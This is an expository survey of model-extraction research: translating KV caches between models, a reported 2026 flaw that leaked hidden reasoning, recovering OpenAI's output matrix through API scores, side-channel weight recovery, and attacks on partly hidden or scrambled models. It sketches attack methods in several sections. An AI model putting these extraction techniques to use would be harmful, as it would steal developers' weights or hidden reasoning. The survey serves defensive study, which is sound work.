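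Closely related models may be a partial exception. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B have the same number of layers and the same cache dimensions, as do the two smallest Qwen3 models. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes inserting one model's cache directly into the other model in its pair, layer by layer, with no training. Matching dimensions allow such a transfer to run but don't guarantee that the receiving model can use the cache, and most pairs of models don't have matching dimensions.

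A trained translator can be surprisingly simple. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes KV-Lingo, a method for pairs of models that divide text into the same tokens. For each layer, it fits a matrix that turns the first model's cache into the second's:

second model's cache ≈ M · first model's cache

A direct calculation gives a starting version of each matrix, and training then adjusts it to match the second model's behaviour. With a translated cache, the second model performed as well as if it had read the conversation itself, using a fraction of the computation. It also continued to perform well over several rounds of conversation when the software translated each new portion once.

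This result covers an older kind of cache, a plain store of keys and values. Of seven popular families of open models, all but Meta's have moved their newest models away from this design within a year. The newest DeepSeek and Qwen models each combine two or three kinds of stored results, and a translator has to handle all of them.

Fitting KV-Lingo's matrices requires examples from both models, which someone who owns both can easily produce but someone who stole a cache from a secret model could not. For most purposes, the transcript would be more useful to the thief than the cache.

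### Memory kept as text

Notes and user profiles do nothing until a model reads them, but almost any language model can use them. An assistant that keeps a user's job and food allergies in a profile adds that text to the start of each new conversation. A persona can also be supplied this way, as a written description of a character's name, manner and history. Copying a profile or persona to another company's model requires no training and no access to the first model.

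Pouransari and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of text and learned memory on three models. They gave the models passages from the same 21-gigabyte copy of Wikipedia, chosen to match each question. They also tested the models with memory banks trained for them. The scores are averages on tests that need specific facts.

| Model | Alone | With Wikipedia passages | With its own memory bank |
|---|---|---|---|
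| 160 million weights | 32.8% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| 410 million weights | 38.5% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| 1.4 billion weights | 46.9% | 49.2% | 52.4% |

The same Wikipedia text helped all three models without any training, while the more effective banks had to be trained separately. The smallest model with Wikipedia still scored 12 points lower than the largest model without it. Passages from 70 terabytes of general web pages slightly lowered all three models' scores.

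Copying a user's profile and past conversations to another model should have a similar effect. The new model would have the same facts about the user and could continue the conversation in the same persona, but its reasoning would be no better or worse. It would also lack any habits the old model learned through training, unlike after an adapter transfer with Heirloom.

### Reasoning that moved between OpenAI models

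Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps are also memory in the form of text. Leading providers hide the steps from customers. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* explains that these providers send the customer's software an encrypted copy, which the software returns with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier work. The paper also found that a provider's models could use each other's encrypted copies.

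OpenAI uses a similar arrangement when conversations become too long. A process called compaction replaces the history with a shorter version. According to *Compaction*, in OpenAI's documentation, this version includes an encrypted item that carries over important information and reasoning.

In October 2026 the security company Xint disclosed a flaw in this process. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Xint's researchers could obtain the raw reasoning of OpenAI's frontier models, which customers normally can't see. The flaw also let them move this reasoning from one model to another, according to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026). *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) warned that the flaw had made large-scale copying of leading models' abilities possible.

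The researchers moved a written record of how a model had worked through particular tasks. They did not obtain the model's weights, and the model that received the record did not become more capable. The transfer was possible because the encrypted record was text, which a second model could read directly. A key-value cache would have been less portable.

The record is valuable even without the weights. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, explains that hidden reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer and help others reproduce a model's capabilities. The company had found a campaign, dating back to at least early July, to extract such reasoning. The people behind it had not broken the encryption or gained access to stored conversations.

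OpenAI later tested how much the exact wording of a model's reasoning matters. Researchers trained models on coding and defensive security tasks, giving some the exact reasoning and others only high-level summaries. The models trained on the exact reasoning did better. In OpenAI's own attack tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarizes these results from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

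Unlike a user profile, saved reasoning can help rebuild a model's abilities, because it contains worked examples of those skills. A model that reads one of these examples gets help only with the task at hand. To give a model a lasting ability, someone has to collect many examples and train the model on them, which changes its weights.

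## Fragments recovered from outside: OpenAI's final layer and the first layers of a network on a chip

The researchers who exposed OpenAI's hidden reasoning in 2026 obtained text but no weights. Weights are harder to get from outside because a company that sells access to a model sends customers only its outputs. Researchers have still recovered fragments from both ends of neural networks without seeing the networks' files. They calculated the last matrix of two OpenAI language models from their outputs. In simulations, they worked out the layers of image-recognition networks from the power a chip would use to run them.

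### Why outputs give away the last matrix

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to extract precise information about a commercial language model's weights through its public interface. Their method relies on the model's last step, in which the output matrix produces the token scores:

scores = W · x

Here *x* is the vector that leaves the last layer, and *W* is the output matrix, with one row per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 4,096 numbers in *x* determine all 128,256 scores, so the scores can't vary independently.

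To see what an outsider can learn from this, suppose a model has a vocabulary of four words and a final vector of only two numbers, *a* and *b*.

| Word | Row of W | Score |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | a |
| dog | (0, 1) | b |
| sat | (1, 1) | a + b |
| ran | (2, −1) | 2a − b |

The outsider sees neither the matrix nor the vectors, only the scores that come back for three prompts:

| Word | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
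|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| sat | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| ran | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The third column is the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns. The rank of a table is the smallest number of columns that can be mixed to produce all the others. Here the rank is 2, which is also the width of the model's vector.

The same holds for a real model. If *Q* is the table of scores for many prompts and *H* is the table of the corresponding vectors, then

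Q = W · H

and the rank of *Q* can't be greater than the width, however many prompts the outsider sends. With enough varied prompts it almost always equals the width.

The scores also contain a version of the matrix itself. The first two columns of the toy table give the rows (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0). These are not the true rows, but the relations between the words are intact. The row for "sat", for example, is still the sum of the rows for "cat" and "dog". The two versions differ only by a change of coordinates:

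recovered matrix = W · G

In the toy example, *G* is a 2 × 2 matrix. The outsider can't determine it, because a model that used W · G and expressed its vectors in matching coordinates would produce the same scores. For a model of width 2,048, *G* contains about 4.2 million unknown numbers.

### Five OpenAI models

Commercial services do not normally show customers the full list of scores. But in 2023, OpenAI and Google offered interfaces that returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues found that they could reconstruct all the scores by combining the two features.

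The researchers first tested the method on six open models. Because computers round their numbers, no column of real scores is an exact mixture of the others, so they looked for the point beyond which extra columns added only rounding error. This gave the correct width to within one for five of the models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768, and then found that the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

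With OpenAI's approval, they then tried the method on five of the company's production models. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
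| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the whole matrix only from ada and babbage. For the other three models, they estimated the cost but did not extract the weights, for security reasons. At OpenAI's request, they kept the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models secret and deleted all the data they had obtained. Although the extractions cost little, they took up to 20 million requests for ada's matrix and up to 40 million for babbage's.

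After the researchers used the true matrix to find the best *G*, the recovered weights had a typical error of 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In the open models, a matrix of random starting weights was off by about 0.02. An outsider without the true matrix would have to leave *G* unknown. An outsider might be able to find *G* for models whose weights are stored in only 4 or 8 bits, because only one choice of *G* would put every weight on one of the few permitted values. Finding that choice is a very hard computational problem in general, and Carlini and colleagues did not attempt it.

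The researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how the companies responded. The researchers notified them in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both restricted requests that combine token probabilities with adjusted scores, which makes the recovery considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never let customers adjust scores, so its models were not vulnerable.

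Developers can also disguise a model's width. Carlini and colleagues added small random components to GPT-2 Small's final step. This made the model look 1,024 numbers wide but hardly affected its predictions. A width measured from outside is therefore uncertain unless the developer confirms it, as OpenAI did here.

### What the final matrix is good for

The output matrix can't generate text on its own because all the layers that produce its input are missing. The equivalent matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 525 million weights, about 6.5% of the model.

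The recovered matrix doesn't work directly in a host either, even if the host is the rest of the original model. In the toy example, the true vector for the first prompt is (3, 1), and the true matrix gives "ran" the highest score. The recovered matrix turns the same vector into scores of 10, 5, 15 and 15, so "sat" and "ran" tie. The host would need the missing *G* to convert its vectors first. Someone who had all the other layers could find *G*, but they could just as easily calculate the true matrix from the same scores, so they wouldn't need the recovered copy.

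Width is the most useful thing an outsider learns, because it gives a rough idea of a model's size. LLaMA 7B is 4,096 numbers wide and LLaMA 65B is 8,192. Width is a much weaker guide to the size of mixture-of-experts models, which can add experts without becoming wider. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about 36 billion weights but is the same width as Pythia-1.4B, an older open model with 1.4 billion.

The matrix could help somewhat in rebuilding a model. Someone could train new layers to go before the matrix without knowing *G*, because those layers could learn to produce vectors in the recovered coordinates. But the new layers would still have to learn nearly everything the original ones do. Carlini and colleagues did not test whether the matrix would reduce the training needed, and they saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing it. They left open whether such recovery is a greater threat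 than distillation, training a new model on the old one's answers.

The matrix may be more useful for investigating a model than for copying it. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) describes using it to detect whether a given text was in the training data. The test depends on how small changes to the final weights would affect the model's error on that text. An outsider normally can't calculate this, but can with the recovered matrix, up to the same unknown change of coordinates.

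The method is unlikely to work on earlier layers. The rank argument requires the scores to be a matrix multiplied by a vector. Before the output matrix, the model repeatedly applies operations that are not matrix multiplications, and even one of them makes the argument fail. To recover early layers, researchers have started from the input end of the network and used a different source of information.

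### Reading weights from a chip's power use

Companies increasingly run trained networks on devices such as smart cameras, drones and cars. A device's software may prevent its owner from reading the weights, but the owner can still measure the device's power use, which varies slightly with the numbers the chip is processing. Security researchers have long used such measurements to recover secret keys from smart cards.

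Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, investigated whether power measurements could reveal the weights in every layer of a trained network. Earlier work had mostly recovered a few weights from the first layers, often in networks with random weights. Qaiss and colleagues simulated the power measurements, assuming noise-free recordings and an attacker who already knew the network's design. Their results therefore show what is possible in ideal conditions and don't demonstrate an attack on a physical chip.

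The method tries possible values for each weight in turn and keeps the one that best explains the recordings. The researchers applied it to three networks that sort small pictures into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Each recording captures a network processing one picture.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Recordings needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
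| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | more than 200,000 |

The copy of VGG-11 had every layer and was as accurate as the original, but some of its weights were wrong. Many of the weights in the second-to-last layer were wrong, which made no difference because they were always multiplied by zero. Small errors elsewhere often disappeared when the network rounded a sum or replaced a negative number with zero. Recovering the weights exactly was much harder. Even 150,000 recordings did not give every weight of the eight-layer network, whereas fewer than ten noise-free recordings are enough to recover a key of AES, a standard cipher.

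Recovery failed in ResNet-18 mainly because of the network's depth, not its size, since it has only slightly more weights than VGG-11. In VGG-11, about 500 recordings were enough for an approximate recovery of the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. A classifier gradually discards the differences between pictures in the same category, so its deeper layers receive less varied numbers, and more candidate weights fit the recordings equally well. Even with 200,000 recordings, the method failed in ResNet-18's second-to-last layer, after a calculation that would cost more than $5,000 on rented processors.

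An attacker can tell where the recovery begins to fail, because the best candidate for a weight no longer stands out from the rest. To test how useful the layers recovered before that point are, Qaiss and colleagues kept them, gave the remaining layers random weights and trained the network on up to 50,000 labelled pictures. They aimed for an accuracy within 1.1 percentage points of the original's, which meant about 91.5% for ResNet-18 and 91.7% for VGG-11.

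In all three networks, recovering more layers substantially reduced the number of labelled pictures needed to reach this goal. The first layers therefore help rebuild the model, even though they can't classify a picture without the layers that follow. The researchers compared them with a network trained from scratch, which probably overstates their value to a thief, because a thief could also start with the first layers of a freely available trained image network.

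A partial copy can help someone attack a model as well as replace it, an advantage that a public network might not offer. The researchers slightly changed pictures so that the network rebuilt with the recovered layers would misclassify them, then showed the same pictures to the original. The more layers the two networks shared, the more often the original misclassified the pictures too.

Real measurements would reveal much less than the simulated ones. Even a little noise increased the number of recordings needed for the eight-layer network about a hundredfold. The researchers also estimated the noise in an earlier experiment on a physical chip and applied it to EfficientNet-B0, another image network. With more than 12 million recordings, they recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's 864 weights exactly and 1.74% of the second layer's, so an attacker would not have a complete layer to build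 on under those conditions.

### Assembling a classifier from recovered pieces

Recovery from outside often leaves gaps throughout a network instead of yielding a complete set of first layers. An attacker can try to fill these gaps through training. *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes earlier attacks that caused hardware errors to determine some of the bits in a network's weights, then learned the rest. These attacks worked on image networks such as VGG-11 and ResNet-34, but only on certain shared servers or on devices the attacker fully controlled.

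In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tried to build working classifiers from incomplete information about individual neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by a row of weights and adds a constant. The recovery method gives only the ratios between those weights, so it can't distinguish (1, −2) from (2, −4). This often matters little because later weights can make up for the difference. It also can't distinguish (1, −2) from (−1, 2), which matters more because a neuron with the second set of weights responds to the opposite inputs.

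The researchers therefore had to estimate each neuron's sign and constant, train replacements for the missing neurons and fit a new output layer. For these steps they used the categories that the original network assigned to thousands of inputs. They then measured how often the rebuilt network assigned the same category as the original, and compared that rate with the rate for a network trained on the original's outputs without any recovered directions.

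| Original network | Directions recovered | Agreement, rebuilt network | Agreement, trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, standard neurons | 139 of 256 | 100% | 100% |
| Artificial data, leaky neurons | 226 of 256 | 100% | 100% |
| Small pictures, standard neurons | 499 of 832 | 56.4% | 50.3% |
| Small pictures, leaky neurons | 807 of 832 | 58.3% | 52.9% |

Standard neurons output zero when their result is negative, while leaky neurons let 1% of it through.

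In the first row's test, training on the answers alone did as well as training that also used the recovered directions, so the directions made no measurable difference. The result therefore does not show that about half the neurons are enough to recover a whole network. The artificial data consisted of clusters of points that are easy to separate. The assembled pieces of the network agreed with the original only 14% of the time before the researchers fitted a new output layer, and 100% of the time afterward.

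The two networks could differ even at 100% agreement. On random inputs unlike the original data, agreement for the network in the first row fell to 43%, compared with 33% for the network trained on answers only. About half the recovered neurons had the wrong sign, no better than guessing. The new output layer had learned to sort the familiar inputs correctly despite these errors.

The picture results are better evidence that the directions help, since using them raised agreement by five to six percentage points. That gain is small given that the researchers had 97% of the directions in one of the networks. The original networks were also poor classifiers, with accuracies of about 51% and 52%, and both rebuilt versions scored 46.6%.

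An outside attacker would probably do worse, because the extraction program read the original network's internal values and used its true weights to work on the deeper layers. For leaky neurons, it also selected directions by comparing them with the correct ones. When Biswas and colleagues removed one of these aids, the number of directions recovered from the larger artificial-data network with standard neurons fell from 142 to 24 out of 256. They acknowledge that their experiments don't demonstrate an attack that uses only a network's answers. The comparison in the table is also uneven, because the rebuilt networks benefited from information that the networks trained on answers did not have.

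### From small image networks to language models

These image networks are much smaller than current language models. Llama 3.1 8B has about 700 times as many weights as ResNet-18. Depth is probably the greater difficulty for power measurements, since the number of recordings needed seems to grow exponentially with the number of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 transformer layers, each with several matrices. Qaiss and colleagues think their method is unlikely to work on such models. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, reached a similar conclusion on its blog, *Computer Architecture Today*. Measurements of this kind have revealed the design of networks, but no existing method can reliably recover weights on the scale of a large language model.

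Qaiss and colleagues tested networks that calculate with 16-bit fractions, where rounding makes neighbouring weights hard to tell apart. They suggest that networks that calculate with whole numbers, as some on phones and other small devices do, might be easier to recover, but they did not test any.

The tests also provide little evidence about language models. An image network only has to choose one of ten categories, and a new output layer can compensate for many errors inside it. The shortened Llama and Qwen models often passed multiple-choice tests after losing much of their ability to write mathematics or code, so matching a classifier's choices would be weak evidence that a rebuilt language model could write.

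If someone did recover the first layers of a language model, the likely benefit would again be less training. Xu and colleagues found that starting from half the layers of a Llama model gave a better result than starting from random weights after the same amount of retraining, although they chose which layers to keep and had exact copies of them. Adding a final matrix recovered through the public interface would still leave the layers in between missing, and the first layers would produce vectors in different coordinates from those the recovered matrix needs. Training would have to supply both the missing layers and the conversion between coordinates.

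## Models split so that the exposed part should be useless

A vendor can give customers most of a model and hold back a small part, hoping the rest will be useless without it. Attacks on these split models are the most direct test of how much of a model must be withheld to make the rest useless.

### Protected hardware and exposed layers

Organizations with sensitive data, such as hospitals and banks, often can't send it to an outside AI service, so they want to run the model on their own machines. But anyone who controls a machine can usually copy the weights from its memory. To prevent this, a vendor could keep the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. But most are too slow for a whole language model because they have little memory and no fast graphics processor. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions,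 Leaking Structure*, note that protected graphics processors are still largely limited to Nvidia's recent server chips.

Researchers have therefore proposed running a few layers in the protected area and the rest on an ordinary graphics processor. The two parts exchange vectors as the model runs, and the customer can fine-tune the exposed layers. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 studies of the security of models on users' devices. About half of the defences in those studies concern theft of the model, compared with a quarter of the attacks.

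### What the exposed part is worth to an attacker

*TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual test for image networks. The attacker copies the exposed weights and fills in the missing ones from a public model of the same design. The attacker then sends inputs to the protected model, records its answers and trains the assembled copy on them. *TensorShield* limits the number of these inputs to less than 1% of the number of training examples.

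The researchers then repeat the attack with every weight hidden. In an illustration by Sun and colleagues, the original is 90% accurate, an attacker with no private weights reaches 60%, and one with the exposed weights reaches 85%. No choice of hidden layers can prevent the first 60 points, because the attacker gets them from the public model and the recorded answers. A fair figure for the exposed part is therefore

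(accuracy with the exposed weights − accuracy with none) / (original accuracy − accuracy with none)

which here is 25/30, or 83%.

Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues (2022) used a weaker test in an earlier paper, *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference*. They wanted to run image networks on an untrusted server with the weights encrypted. Computing on encrypted weights is very slow, so they asked how many weights the owner could leave unencrypted. They measured the attacker's advantage, meaning accuracy with the exposed weights minus accuracy with none. The table gives this advantage in percentage points when the researchers hid randomly chosen weights and the attacker replaced them with zeros. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour pictures and MNIST of handwritten digits.

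| Share of weights hidden | CIFAR-10 network | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 89.2 |
| 10% | 33.3 | 88.3 |
| 20% | 18.2 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 83.8 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 72.0 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 28.3 |

Hiding 10% of the weights removed about half of the attacker's advantage on CIFAR-10, and hiding 20% removed about three quarters. When the researchers hid the largest weights instead, the reductions were 68% and 88%, respectively. In each case they also hid the constants that neurons add to their sums, and hiding those constants alone cut the advantage to 47.9 points. The digit network, which has only three layers with weights, tolerated the loss of a much larger share of its weights.

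Rizomiliotis and colleagues concluded that an owner could expose up to 80% of the CIFAR-10 network's weights with practically no loss of security. But they assumed the attacker had too little data to retrain anything. Their experiment shows that a network missing many of its weights doesn't work alone, but not whether it would help someone rebuild the original.

### Hiding the first or last layers of Llama 2

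Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tested language models with 1.3 to 70 billion weights against an attacker who can retrain them. The attacker knows the model's design, has all the exposed weights and substitutes random values for the hidden ones. The attacker then trains this model on the original model's answers to 51,000 prompts, half of them practice questions for MMLU and half general instructions.

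The researchers hid either the first two or the last two of Llama 2 70B's 80 layers. The scores below are for the attacker's retrained copy.

| Test | Original | All layers hidden | First two hidden | Last two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 63.1% | 23.0% | 23.2% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 73.5% | 0% | 0% | 52.7% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 53.2% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% |
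| HumanEval (code) | 25.0% | 0% | 0% | 13.4% |
| Average share of original score, all tests | 100% | 22.6% | 21.7% | 74.9% |

The attacker regained all of the MMLU score and about half of the mathematics and code scores when the last two layers were missing. Without the first two layers, however, the other 78 were useless to this attacker. That copy scored close to zero on every test that required a written answer, and the remaining 22% came from guessing on multiple-choice tests.

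Which layers were hidden mattered far more than how much of the model was hidden. Huang and colleagues also tested a scheme that exposes only the first six layers and hides the other 92.5% of the model, but it protected Llama 2 70B no better than hiding only the first two layers did. Hiding only the last layer, as an earlier scheme called DarkneTZ does, let attackers regain between 74% and 89% of the original scores in four models. When the attackers' training set for Llama 2 7B grew from 51,000 to 500,000 examples, the share they regained rose from 86.5% to 96.9% with the last layer hidden, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% with the first layer hidden instead.

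The hidden part must still be a minimum size. Hiding a small piece of the first layer of Llama 2 7B left attackers with up to 85% of the original performance, and full protection required hiding the whole layer, about 200 million weights. Mistral 7B required hiding about 100 million weights, less than one layer. Phi-1.5, a much smaller model from Microsoft, required hiding 7% of its weights.

Vendors have a reason to hide no more layers than necessary, because customers can fine-tune only the layers they hold. When either the first two or the last two layers of Llama 2 70B were hidden, fine-tuning the rest for mathematics produced a score of about 62.5%, compared with 64.1% when nothing was hidden. In Llama 2 7B, hiding five layers instead of one lowered the mathematics score after fine-tuning from 29% to 21%.

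### The transition layer

Huang and colleagues hid one layer of Llama 2 7B at a time and repeated the attack to see how far from the start a hidden layer still protects the model. Averaged over all tests, protection was nearly complete up to about layer 14 of 32 and weakened steadily for later layers. The "transition layer", their term for the point where protection starts to weaken, was around layer 24 in Mistral 7B and within the first two layers in two small Phi models.

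The individual scores show a less tidy picture. The layers in this table are numbered from 0 to 31.

| Hidden layer | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 45.8% | 57.2% | 20.2% |
| 0 | 24.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 43.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 20 | 49.4% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 24 | 49.7% | 15.7% | 0.8% |
| 28 | 50.8% | 33.2% | 6.9% |
| 30 | 50.6% | 42.3% | 15.8% |
| All | 24.5% | 0% | 0% |

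The copy recovered almost all of its multiple-choice ability once the hidden layer was past the middle, partly because the attack set included MMLU practice questions. It recovered the ability to write out answers only when the hidden layer was close to the end. In Mistral 7B, even hiding layer 30 reduced the copy's GSM8K score from 38.2% to 0.3%, while its MMLU score was still 50.4%, compared with 62.5% for the original. A vendor who mainly wants to protect mathematics can therefore choose from more layers than the average suggests.

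The researchers support the idea of a transition with a theorem about a simplified, infinitely deep transformer that has attention but no feed-forward blocks. In this model, each layer doubles whatever the vectors at different positions have in common. It multiplies the differences between them by at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1. If an attacker fills a layer near the start wrongly, the common part has many layers in which to outgrow the differences. Eventually every position carries the same vector, and the model can no longer tell one token from another. The theorem puts the boundary at the fraction

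α* = log₂( 2 / (1 + β) )

of the model's depth. For β = 0.5, this is about 41% of the way through. Beyond the boundary, the differences can survive whatever the attacker puts in the missing layer.

The theorem only weakly explains the experiments. For an early layer, it predicts the same collapse for almost any weights, including those ordinary training would produce, so it doesn't explain why the original works and the copy fails. Real models also have feed-forward blocks and a limited number of layers.

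The residual stream offers a simpler explanation for the difference between the two ends of the model. When only the last layer is missing, the stream already contains nearly everything the model has computed, so the attacker's replacement has to learn just one final correction, whereas a replacement for the first layer has to produce output that suits every later layer.

The attack on the layers in between probably failed for a different reason. The attacker replaced the missing layer with random weights, which disturbed the stream, and then failed to repair the damage. Most layers of Llama 2 7B can be removed individually with little harm, so the attacker could have left the missing layer out and started with a model that nearly works. The results therefore probably overstate how well hiding a middle layer protects the model. The case for hiding the first layer is stronger, since models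 also collapse when researchers remove that layer.

The attacker's training set was also small. Examples were limited to 512 tokens, so even the largest attack set contained at most 256 million tokens, while Xu and colleagues used 50 billion to repair a Llama model missing half its layers. A thief could train on much more data than Huang and colleagues did, and nobody knows how much is needed to replace a missing first layer.

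### Choosing what to hide

Testing every possible set of hidden layers by attacking it would take too long, so Huang and colleagues use a shortcut in their own scheme, SOLID. They fill the hidden layers with random weights and measure the model's prediction error on 1,500 examples, without any retraining:

difficulty = average error with random weights in the hidden layers

The method hides one more layer at a time, starting from the first, until the error is at least 95% of what it would be if every layer were random. In Llama 2 7B, hiding the first layer is enough. The error was 11.1 when only the first layer was random, 11.2 when all layers were random, and 3.1 when only layer 30 was random.

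In four of the models, higher difficulty scores were strongly associated with worse results for the attacker (correlations between −0.92 and −0.98). The relationship almost disappeared in OPT-350M, an older model with 350 million weights, where hiding the middle layers gave the best protection. A vendor therefore can't assume that hiding the first layers is best for every model. The score also has the same weakness as the attack, because it measures the harm done by random weights rather than by missing layers.

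Sun and colleagues use a different rule to choose which matrices to hide in small image networks. They argue that even a vital matrix is not worth hiding if an attacker could easily retrain it or take a similar one from a public model. Their scheme, TensorShield, scores each matrix by combining its importance with how differently the private and public models respond to the same pictures. Hiding the highest-scoring matrices protected the networks almost as well as hiding everything, and the networks ran almost six times as fast on average as under schemes that protect every layer. TensorShield also lowered the attacker's accuracy by 28.5% on average compared with earlier schemes that hide only the first or last layers.

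Llama 2 may be an example of the problem that Sun and colleagues describe. If a vendor fine-tuned a public model and hid the first two layers of the new version, an attacker could replace them with the same layers from the public version. Fine-tuning often changes weights only a little, so hiding them might protect almost nothing. The experiments with random weights apply better to a vendor who trained a model from scratch and never released any version of it.

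### Scrambled weights

A vendor can also give customers every weight in scrambled form instead of withholding some layers. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, compare this to a lock and key. The vendor shuffles the rows or columns of each matrix and stores the correct order in the protected area. The graphics processor does the heavy multiplication with the shuffled matrix, and the protected area rearranges the numbers to get the right result. Without the correct order, the model produces nonsense.

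Someone who steals scrambled files and works out the key has the complete model, with no loss of quality and no retraining, because the files contain all of the model's information. If a layer is missing instead, the thief doesn't have the information in it and can only replace it by training.

Attackers have worked out several such keys. According to Liu and colleagues, the 2025 paper *Game of Arrows* broke five widely used schemes by comparing the scrambled weights with those of the public model the vendor had started from. It also proposed a stronger scheme, ArrowCloak, which also disguises the weights' values. Liu and colleagues defeated ArrowCloak in August 2026. In six tests on models that classify, divide up or generate images or classify text, they matched 99.92–100% of the scrambled pieces to their original positions. Their rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals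 for 94.4–99.5% of inputs, and the accuracy of the two differed by at most 1.6 percentage points.

The attack needed the scrambled weights and the public starting model, but no access to the working system. It would not apply directly to a model that a vendor trained from scratch. The models were also small by current standards, and the best known were BERT and GPT-2. When Liu and colleagues strengthened the disguise in one text classifier, the rebuilt version agreed with the original only 48% of the time, but they could still work out the positions of 99.98% of the pieces. The stronger disguise also adds computation in the protected area, which scrambling was meant to avoid.

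ArrowCloak's designers argued that breaking it was as hard as solving a mathematical problem that modern encryption relies on. Liu and colleagues found that the argument runs in the wrong direction. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve the hard problem. The designers had shown only that ArrowCloak's equations can be written in a form similar to that problem.

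Saini and colleagues defeated another kind of scheme without needing a public starting model. They recovered the secret order and the original weights of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack also worked at the dimensions of models with 405 billion weights. It exploited a shortcut that designers had taken to make the protected area fast enough, and removing the shortcut would make the scheme much slower. The attack works even if the protected hardware is perfectly secure, so more secure hardware would not have prevented it.

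### Sharing only some layers for merging

Organizations sometimes split models to cooperate. In model merging, several organizations fine-tune the same public model for different tasks, then combine the weights into one model that can do all the tasks. In partial merging, each organization shares only its first layers and keeps its last layers private. In a 2026 conference paper, *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging*, Wu, Hao and Lim tested whether a dishonest participant could copy another participant's complete model.

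The experiments used CLIP image encoders and normally shared 75% of the layers. Every participant receives the merged layers, and an attacker may also know the victim's own shared layers, the structure of the private layers or some of the victim's data. The attacker sends about 100 pictures to the victim's model and trains a substitute for the private layers on the outputs. An attacker who knows the structure of the private layers starts the substitute from the public model's weights.

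The table shows the copy's accuracy for the smallest encoder. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the copy is more accurate than the victim's partially merged model, which scored 52.8% on textures and 67.7% on satellite photos.

| What the attacker knows | Textures | Satellite photos |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 2.4% | 15.7% |
| Structure only | 2.7% | 48.5% |
| Some data only | 18.9% | 60.1% |
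| Shared layers only | 37.3% | 53.7% |
| Structure and some data | 49.9% | 65.5% |
| Shared layers and some data | 68.4% | 96.8% |
| Shared layers and structure | 85.2% | 98.4% |
| All three | 62.9% | 96.3% |

The victim's shared layers were not enough to make a good copy by themselves, but they were enough when the attacker had either kind of extra knowledge. This agrees with what Huang and colleagues found, that the last layers are easy to replace. Sharing more layers generally helped the attacker. On satellite photos, the copy outperformed the merged model for almost every split the researchers tried, including some that kept most of the layers private. Most of the private layers were probably similar enough to the public ones that the attacker could start from the public ones.

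The pattern is less regular in the larger encoders. In the largest, an attacker who knew only the structure reached 93.8% on satellite photos, while one who also had the victim's shared layers reached 52.5%. Extra knowledge should not make an attack harder, so some of these figures probably reflect unstable training. Wu and colleagues recommend that a trusted organization do the merging, so participants never see each other's original layers.

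### Models that no participant holds

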